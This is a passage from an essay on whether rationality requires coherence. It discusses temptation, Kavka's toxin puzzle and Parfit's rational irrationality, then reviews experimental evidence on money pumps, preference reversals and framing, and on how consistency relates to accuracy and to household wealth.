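while staying in all week is worth 0. She would judge the week in the same way on any of the other evenings. A policy of resisting temptation therefore gives her a better week by the preferences she has every evening, including the preferences that tempt her.

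Some philosophers conclude that it is rational to follow such a policy even when this means acting against one's preferences at the time. Thoma argues that this reasoning fails if preferences among outcomes are the standard of instrumental rationality, as its supporters assume. By that standard, what Lena should do on Wednesday depends on her preferences that day, and she prefers to go out, given what she does on the other evenings. If more basic desires are the standard, the reasoning is usually unnecessary. Lena wants fun and good marks all week, and her preference on Wednesday may misrepresent how much she wants each. If it does, she can have a reason to stay in that doesn't depend on the benefits of a policy.

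Temptation is therefore a poor argument against coherence. Lena has trouble because she values the same evening at 1 on some days and at 3 on another. If she always valued it at 1, she would stay in every time, with no temptation to resist. Her case is instead an argument against the rule of following whatever preferences one has at the moment of choice.

### The toxin puzzle

Lena would benefit from acting differently, but in a case that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, the reward is for a state of mind. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) reproduces his statement of it. A billionaire offers a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day, with no lasting effects. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it, and if she forms the intention, the money will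 be in her account hours before the time to drink it.

The offer seems easy to accept, but a clear-headed person may be unable to do so:

1. By the afternoon, she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin cannot change that.
2. She will then have a reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it.
3. She knows at midnight that she will act on her reasons, so she expects not to drink it.
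4. She cannot sincerely intend to do what she is sure she won't do.
5. So she does not form the intention, and she loses $1 million.

In the toxin puzzle, someone who failed to think ahead could form the intention to drink the toxin and collect the money. *Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein 2003) compares the puzzle with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if he expects the player to take that box and leave a second one. The player wants beforehand to be the sort of person who takes one box, but wants to take both when the time comes.

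The rules forbid the woman to create an outside incentive, such as a bet with a friend that she will drink. Chappell (2009) discusses the suggestion that she make a firm promise to herself to drink, in the hope that the promise will give her a new reason to do so. But she can presumably release herself from that promise once she has the money. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice, that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, also applies. A defender of resolute choice could answer that she should drink, because $1 million is worth a day's illness. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models the puzzle mathematically and finds that acting on the model would be irrational, which makes the model useless to a rational player.

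The million dollars gives her a good reason to want to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. If she believed she had no reason to drink and intended to drink anyway, her attitudes would clash, and she would be rich because of it. So structural rationality can cost a person money. This counts against coherence only if rational attitudes are always the ones that pay best.

### Rational irrationality

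Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to make oneself disposed to do it. In an example named after the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber sees that threats are now pointless and leaves. Taking the drug was rational because it gave the family the best chance of survival, but according to Parfit, burning the manuscripts was still irrational.

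The philosopher David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that benefits the person who has it, and so argued that it is rational to keep promises even when breaking them would be better for you. Parfit tests this view with two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb and tries to enslave the other with threats, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the other man to refuse and die, because it was reasonable to acquire the disposition to ignore threats.

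Gauthier later revised his view to require that a person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit changes the story so that the man would have died long ago if he had not started ignoring threats, which means the disposition has made his life go better. But a rescue party has just landed, and if he hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. The revised view still implies that he should refuse and die. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition benefit the person at the time he acts. Parfit points out that Gauthier would then lose his defence of keeping promises, because a reputation for keeping them helps when people make an agreement but may no longer help when one of them could secretly break it.

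Gauthier also argued from the case of nuclear deterrence. He thought that if it is rational for a country to adopt a policy of retaliating, one cannot consistently reject the retaliation that the policy requires. David Lewis replied that the intention to retaliate could be rational even if retaliating was not. Parfit agrees with Lewis, because the intention is what makes such a policy work. The acts that follow from a useful disposition can be unwelcome side effects of it.

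Parfit's distinction also applies to the car buyer. It can be rational for her to use a method that sometimes leads to cycles, even if each cycle is a fault in her preferences. Parfit's examples suggest that she may still be open to criticism when any other method would have been worse, which some defenders of mental shortcuts would deny. But the examples also limit the case for coherence, since the usefulness of a consistent price for an hour doesn't show that rationality requires one. Anyone who uses the distinction to defend coherence against the drug and toxin cases needs another argument that incoherence is irrational.

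### The standard each case puts in doubt

Only the cases of the car buyer and the woman with 3,000 beliefs are a problem for the view that people should be as coherent as possible. The other cases count against claims that a defender of coherence doesn't have to make.

| Case | Cause of the gap | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The AIDS denier | Credences that ignore the evidence | Structural rationality as a guide to what one has most reason to believe or do |
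| Indifference to future Tuesdays, and the one-mile limit | Arbitrary ends | All-things-considered rationality, in Kim's sense, as a full account of practical rationality |
| The three cars | A method that saves effort and improves decisions | Structural rationality across decision problems as the test of a good method |
| The 3,000 beliefs | The time it takes to find conflicts | Global coherence as a duty for bounded agents |
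| Lena's evenings out | A temporary change in preferences | Instrumental rationality with present preferences as the measure |
| The toxin and the drug | Rewards for a state of mind | Instrumental benefit as the test of whether attitudes, and the acts that follow from them, are rational |

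## What incoherence has been found to cost people

In philosophical arguments, incoherent agents mostly lose money to imaginary dealers and bookmakers. For a 2016 review, Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that real people had lost anything through incoherence. They searched a database of academic publications for articles that mentioned money pumps or Dutch books together with transitivity or intransitivity. They checked the titles and abstracts of the 107 articles they found, and read in full any that seemed to include a test on people. None of the articles showed anyone repeatedly losing money through cyclic choices among three or more options.

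The result suggests that money pumps are not a common way to lose money. The total of 107 includes articles without experiments, so it is not a count of failed attempts to pump someone. Gustafsson's argument requires only that a pump be possible, so the result does not undermine it.

### The two bets

Researchers have done more to test the cost of preference reversals. The classic experiments use a pair of bets, such as these from Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 study.

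| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 35/36 chance of $4 | 1/36 chance of $1 | $3.86 |
| $ bet | 11/36 chance of $16 | 25/36 chance of $1.50 | $3.85 |

The P bet has the higher probability of winning, and the $ bet has the bigger prize. Many people would rather play the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, while few do the opposite.

In an example from Arkes and colleagues, a woman who starts with $2 chooses lottery ticket A over ticket B, but then says she would sell A for no less than $3 and B for no less than $5. An arbitrageur, who profits from differences between prices, can exploit this inconsistency.

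| Trade | Ticket she holds | Her money |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | None | $2 |
| She buys B for $5 | B | $3 in debt |
| She swaps B for A, which she prefers | A | $3 in debt |
| She sells A for $3 | None | $0 |

She has lost $2, the difference between her two prices. However, $5 was her selling price, and people often ask more for a thing than they would pay for it. If she would pay only $3 for B, the arbitrageur gains nothing. Experimenters can avoid this problem by holding participants to the prices they state. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that Chu and Chu made participants with inconsistent answers go through the losing trades. Losses in such an experiment show what a person's prices would cost her if she had to trade at them, but not that she would have agreed to every trade.

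Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the rule they violate. Only four reported experiments that tested whether people who reversed their preferences then lost money.

| Experiment | Reversals at first | After arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) | Already infrequent | No less frequent, but each cost 39% less on average |
| Chu and Chu (1990), at most two transactions | 39 | 5 |
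| Chu and Chu (1990), no limit | 55 | 1 after three transactions |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) | 33% | Half as many after three rounds, below 5% after nine |
| Cherry and Shogren (2007) | Not given in the review | None after three rounds, except in 2 of 54 people |

None of these experiments used the kind of reversal in the job-offer example. Arkes and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the cost of a conflict between choice and matching, or tested whether such conflicts persist when people are exposed to arbitrage.

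### What people learn from losing money

Participants in these experiments learned quickly, and some of what they learned carried over to other decisions. Loomes and colleagues report that people who had lost money in Chu and Chu's experiment avoided exposing themselves to arbitrage when they saw new pairs of bets. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren extended the test to imaginary choices with no money to lose, where the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Participants became more consistent there too, mainly by lowering their prices for the $ bet. Cherry and Shogren found similar effects when they only explained money pumps, using made-up examples.

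Lowering the price was probably a sensible correction, since paying more than $3.85 for the classic $ bet makes sense only for someone who enjoys risk. But the woman with the two tickets could also have stopped the arbitrageur by raising her price for A to $5. She would then have been consistent but willing to overpay for either ticket. A loss to an arbitrageur, like Petra's conflicting prices for an hour, shows that two prices conflict but not which one is wrong.

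In the laboratory, participants lost money within minutes of stating inconsistent prices, and the connection was obvious. Loomes and colleagues point out that people rarely meet such transparent money pumps in daily life, except in confidence tricks. They suspect that people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by having consistent preferences.

Other losses are harder to notice. Nobody tells Nora that paying for the chore and then accepting the overtime has cost her $6. The arbitrage experiments show that people can correct a conflict once they see what it costs them, but give no estimate of what people lose through conflicts that nobody points out.

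Repeated markets without an arbitrageur resemble ordinary experience more closely, and their results are mixed. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether had people offer bets for sale in a series of auctions. The person who asked the least sold her bet and received the second-lowest asking price. Reversals became much less frequent over five rounds. But when Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets in 2007, preference reversals persisted even though the gap between buying and selling prices shrank.

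Loomes and colleagues offer an explanation for the earlier decline that doesn't involve learning from mistakes. With several sellers, the announced price is the second-lowest asking price, which is less than most of them asked. Sellers who take this price as a hint about what a bet is worth will ask for less in the next round. The effect should be larger for the $ bet, because its big prize makes a reasonable price harder to judge. Reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had discovered a conflict in their own preferences.

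Markets also make only some mistakes costly. Suppose a bet is worth $4 to a seller and she asks $5 for it. If the market price is $3, her mistake costs her nothing, since she wouldn't want to sell at that price anyway. If the market price is $4.50, she misses a gain of $0.50 and has a reason to ask for less next time. Someone can therefore trade for a long time with an inconsistent asking price and never learn that it is wrong.

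### Framing and other rules

Arkes and colleagues also looked for costs of framing effects. They searched by keyword, then checked the relevant studies in a large survey of framing research and 237 later articles that cited it. They found hundreds of demonstrations that people respond to framing, but only one group of studies with even indirect evidence of a cost. In these studies, people negotiated over terms that the experimenters described as either gains or losses. The gain frame usually produced more agreements, which could improve the grades of business students who took part for course credit. But the loss frame sometimes produced higher combined profits, so it isn't clear which frame was costly.

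Another 200 publications dealt with the rule that adding an option should not reverse a preference between two others, but none showed that breaking the rule had left people worse off. To check for omissions, one of the three researchers wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 specialists, asking for cases where incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies named ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed imaginary bets as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with real payoffs.

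Arkes and colleagues discount these betting results partly because nobody tested whether the mistake would survive arbitrage. That standard seems too strict. A bet that two events will both happen wins only if a bet on either one alone would also win, so choosing it for the same prize lowers a person's chance of winning. The mistake still hurts her even if she would learn to avoid it after a few losses. The people who accepted a dominated pair of gambles in Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiment also gave up real money, though only ten pence.

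Another possible cost appears in a study that the review cites for a different purpose. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 27 legal professionals and 127 law students to evaluate realistic rape cases in which DNA was the only evidence. They gave the accuracy of the DNA test either as conditional probabilities or as logically equivalent frequencies, such as the number of people in 100,000 who would match by chance.

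| Format | Professionals who worked out the probability correctly | Professionals who voted guilty | Students who voted guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 13% | 45% | 55% |
| Frequencies | 68% | 32% | 33% |

Arkes and colleagues conclude that courts should use one format consistently, so that defendants receive equal treatment. If real juries respond in the same way, some defendants will go to prison because of how an expert phrased the evidence. The harm would fall on the defendants, so researchers would miss it if they looked only for losses to the incoherent people themselves.

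Some evidence also suggests that incoherent people do better. Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 participants 72 problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and the standard rule for consistent choices over time earned more on average, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success in school. But higher earnings are not always better by a person's own standards, since someone who consistently prefers a smaller payment today to a larger one next month will earn less and may still get what she wants.

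Arkes and colleagues caution that the lack of evidence for harm from incoherence does not show that incoherence is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or they may have looked for it, found none and been unable to publish.

### Coherence and correspondence

These disputes belong to a wider disagreement in psychology about how to judge people's thinking. Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence from correspondence, a judgment's agreement with the facts. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, examines his claim that psychologists disagree about how competent people are because they use different criteria. Kahneman, Tversky and their followers usually tested judgments against logic and probability theory, and found many errors. Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested whether simple methods gave accurate answers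 in realistic environments, and found they often did.

Dunwoody's main example is the use of base rates, which are the frequencies of things in a population. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to judge from a description whether a man was a lawyer or an engineer. The answers hardly changed when the proportion of lawyers in the group he came from changed, although the probability calculus requires them to. Dunwoody, Goodie and Mahan had people predict events over 200 practice trials and told them each time whether they were right. In later trials without feedback, people who had experienced stable base rates followed them 56% of the time, compared with 37% for people who had experienced changing ones.

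In a further experiment, following the base rates led to correct predictions 10% more often for some participants and 10% less often for others. The first group followed the base rates 69% of the time, and the second group 26%. So people who seem to neglect base rates in a written problem may use them well when they can see whether doing so helps.

Dunwoody thinks Hammond is broadly right but draws the line too sharply, because psychologists in both camps have used both kinds of test. He adds a third criterion, whether a judgment helps a person achieve her goals. For example, overestimating one's abilities is inaccurate but may encourage useful risks.

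Perfectly accurate beliefs have to be coherent, since the facts cannot contradict one another, but coherent beliefs can be inaccurate, as the coherent AIDS denier shows. Experiments can test how closely accuracy and coherence go together in ordinary people, but Dunwoody found few that had measured both. Adam and Reyna found that some expert estimates of the risks of sexually transmitted infections were close to the facts, although the same experts made large errors of coherence. In a study of golf putting, by contrast, a measure based on coherence had a correlation of 0.676 with how close the balls came to the target. But putting is a physical skill, and someone who is steady at it may still reason inconsistently.

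### Economists' beliefs about prostate cancer

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, measured both criteria in people unusually well trained in probability. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, they interviewed 133 men, 123 of them economists, about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer.

To measure consistency, the interviewer said that about 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive, and that 2.5% have the disease. He then asked for two probabilities: that a man who tests positive has cancer, and that a man with cancer tests positive. Among 1,000 men, 50 test positive and 25 have cancer. If k men belong to both groups, then

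P(cancer given a positive test) = k/50

P(positive test given cancer) = k/25

The first answer must therefore be half the second, whatever k is. Respondents needed no medical knowledge to get this right.

| Answers | Cancer, given a positive test | Positive test, given cancer | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 34% | 68% | Yes |
| An invented respondent | 5% | 10% | Yes |
| Another invented respondent | 70% | 70% | No |

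The 70% in the middle column of the last row is impossible, because at most 25 of the 50 men who test positive can have cancer. Even so, 36 of the 133 respondents gave an answer above 50% to this question.

To measure accuracy, Berg and colleagues used separate questions about how likely an American man is to be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime and how likely he is to die of it. They scored each respondent by the size of his errors in proportion to the published estimates, which were 17.7% and 2.8%.

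The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, which is effectively zero. (Arkes and colleagues call it "precisely zero".) The 24 perfectly consistent respondents included the two least accurate men in the sample. This group's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2.5 for the other respondents, although the difference could be due to chance.

Consistency also had no visible effect on whether the men had taken the test. Other things being equal, men who said a doctor had influenced them were 27 percentage points more likely to have taken it. Only 46 of 128 said they had weighed the pros and cons. If most of them followed advice, inconsistent beliefs could have done little harm. The study did not measure the men's health or financial losses, so it tests two ways incoherence might have harmed them but does not measure the harm itself.

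Berg and colleagues used different questions for the two scores so that neither would automatically affect the other. As a result, the consistency score mostly measures whether people can reason from figures they have just heard, while the accuracy score measures whether they know some medical facts. There is little reason to expect one to predict the other. The study therefore doesn't conflict with De Bona and Staffel's proof, which concerns how making a person's credences more coherent affects the accuracy of those same credences.

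The sample was also small. Berg and colleagues calculate that they had a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of 1/3, but they could have missed a much weaker one. By the usual statistical standard, the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.22 to 0.13.

### Consistent choices and household wealth

The main evidence that consistent people do better comes from an experiment in the Netherlands with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) found that people who made more consistent choices lived in wealthier households.

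Each participant made 25 decisions online. In each, she divided her budget between points in two accounts, whose prices varied between decisions. At the end, the computer picked one decision and one of its two accounts at random, with equal chances, and paid her €0.25 for each point in that account. Spending the whole budget on the cheaper account gave the highest expected payment, while buying the same number of points in both removed the risk.

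Choi and colleagues tested whether the choices obeyed the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If a woman chooses one allocation when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. She violates the axiom if, in another decision, she chooses the second although the first would have cost less. The axiom also covers longer chains of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices obey it if and only if some utility function accounts for all of them.

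In an invented example, a participant has 100 tokens to spend in each of two decisions.

| Decision | Price of a point in X | Price of a point in Y | Cost of 20 X and 40 Y | Cost of 40 X and 20 Y | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 80 | 20 X and 40 Y |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 80 | 100 | 40 X and 20 Y |

Her two choices fail cross-problem coherence because no single utility function fits both. In each decision, she spent all 100 tokens on one allocation when the one she chose in the other decision would have cost 80. Each choice on its own does fit some utility function, since she might care more about account Y in the first decision and account X in the second.

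Afriat's index measures how serious such conflicts are. It is the largest fraction e, from 0 to 1, for which the conflicts disappear if one allocation counts as preferred to another only when

cost of the other allocation ≤ e × budget

In the example, e is 0.8, so the budgets would have to shrink by 20%. The average score in the experiment was 0.881. People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones.

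The researchers then compared household wealth, excluding pensions, with the score of the person most involved in managing the household's money. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth, holding income, education, occupation and family structure constant. That would be about €17,000 for a household with €93,000, the median before the researchers narrowed the sample. Across several versions of the analysis, the figure ranged from 15% to 19%.

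A weakness of the main analysis is that it measures wealth on a logarithmic scale, which excludes households whose debts exceed their assets. Poor decisions might have hurt these households most. When Choi and colleagues measured wealth in euros instead, to include them, the association was still large but less certain (p = 0.054).

### Ability, and the limits of one task

Wealthy people might score higher because of some other advantage, such as a better education or a higher past income. Choi and colleagues reasoned that, if so, controlling for related facts should weaken the association between score and wealth. Adding income from 2004 and 2006 hardly changed it, and in the 2011 version of the paper they report that adding attitudes to risk and the results of a personality test also changed it little. This makes the simplest alternative explanations less likely, but it doesn't exclude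 an advantage unrelated to anything they measured.

The researchers take the score to reflect general decision-making ability, and don't claim that inconsistency directly reduces people's savings. Economists have more recently begun to study this ability alongside the usual explanations for differences in choices, which *Decisionmaking Quality* (Silverman 2015) lists as constraints, preferences, information and beliefs. Inconsistent choices can come from miscalculating, clicking on the wrong point or using a crude rule to save effort. Someone who often miscalculates may also choose a bad mortgage, and would lose money on it even if it were the only decision she ever made. Her tendency to miscalculate would then cause both the inconsistency and the loss, and the inconsistency itself wouldn't make her poorer.

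Choi and colleagues compared the consistency score with other measures of decision-making from the experiment and the survey. Each of these either did not independently predict wealth or had little connection with consistency. So the score appears to contain information that the other measures lack, although it could reflect attention or skill with numbers. Wealth might also improve the score, since people with investments have more practice dividing money between risky options.

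A perfect consistency score doesn't guarantee good decisions. Someone who always puts all her points in account X is perfectly consistent, even when X is more expensive and Y would give her a larger prize with the same chance of winning. Choi and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter score that also penalizes such choices. It averaged 0.733, compared with 0.881 for the original score.

The experiment also covers only a narrow range of decisions. Participants made 25 versions of the same choice in one sitting, whereas Kim asks about coherence between decisions as different as choosing a job and choosing lunch. Choi and colleagues reply that wealth is the result of countless decisions in many settings, so a score from one task would be unlikely to predict wealth unless the score reflected something general. That is a good reason to think the underlying ability is general, but it doesn't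 show that people with high scores were consistent from one area of life to another.

### Comparing the evidence

The results from the economists and the Dutch households are compatible. The study of economists compared beliefs with medical facts, while the Dutch study compared choices under risk with wealth. Almost all the men at the conference also had advanced training, whereas the Dutch panel included people of every level of education. If consistency goes with good outcomes mainly because both depend on general ability, the link should be harder to detect among economists, whose abilities probably vary less.

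Money pumps are unlikely to explain the difference in wealth. Choi and colleagues defend their measure partly because someone with intransitive preferences could be pumped for unlimited money, but Arkes and colleagues found no record of this happening to anyone repeatedly. Unnoticed waste is a more plausible explanation. Choi and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and others, who found people making strictly dominated choices when using credit. Credit records can show a cost that nobody pointed out to the borrower, but they cover only a small part of a person's finances.

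To find out whether consistency itself makes people better off, researchers would have to change how consistent people are and follow what happens to them. List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, took a step towards this in a study with more than 380 participants aged 6 to 18. They arranged for young people to gain market experience and used the same axiom to test whether it affected their choices. A full test would also need to track participants' money or health over several years. It would have to compare different ways of raising consistency scores, because teaching everyone to put all their points in account X would make their choices perfectly consistent without helping them choose well.
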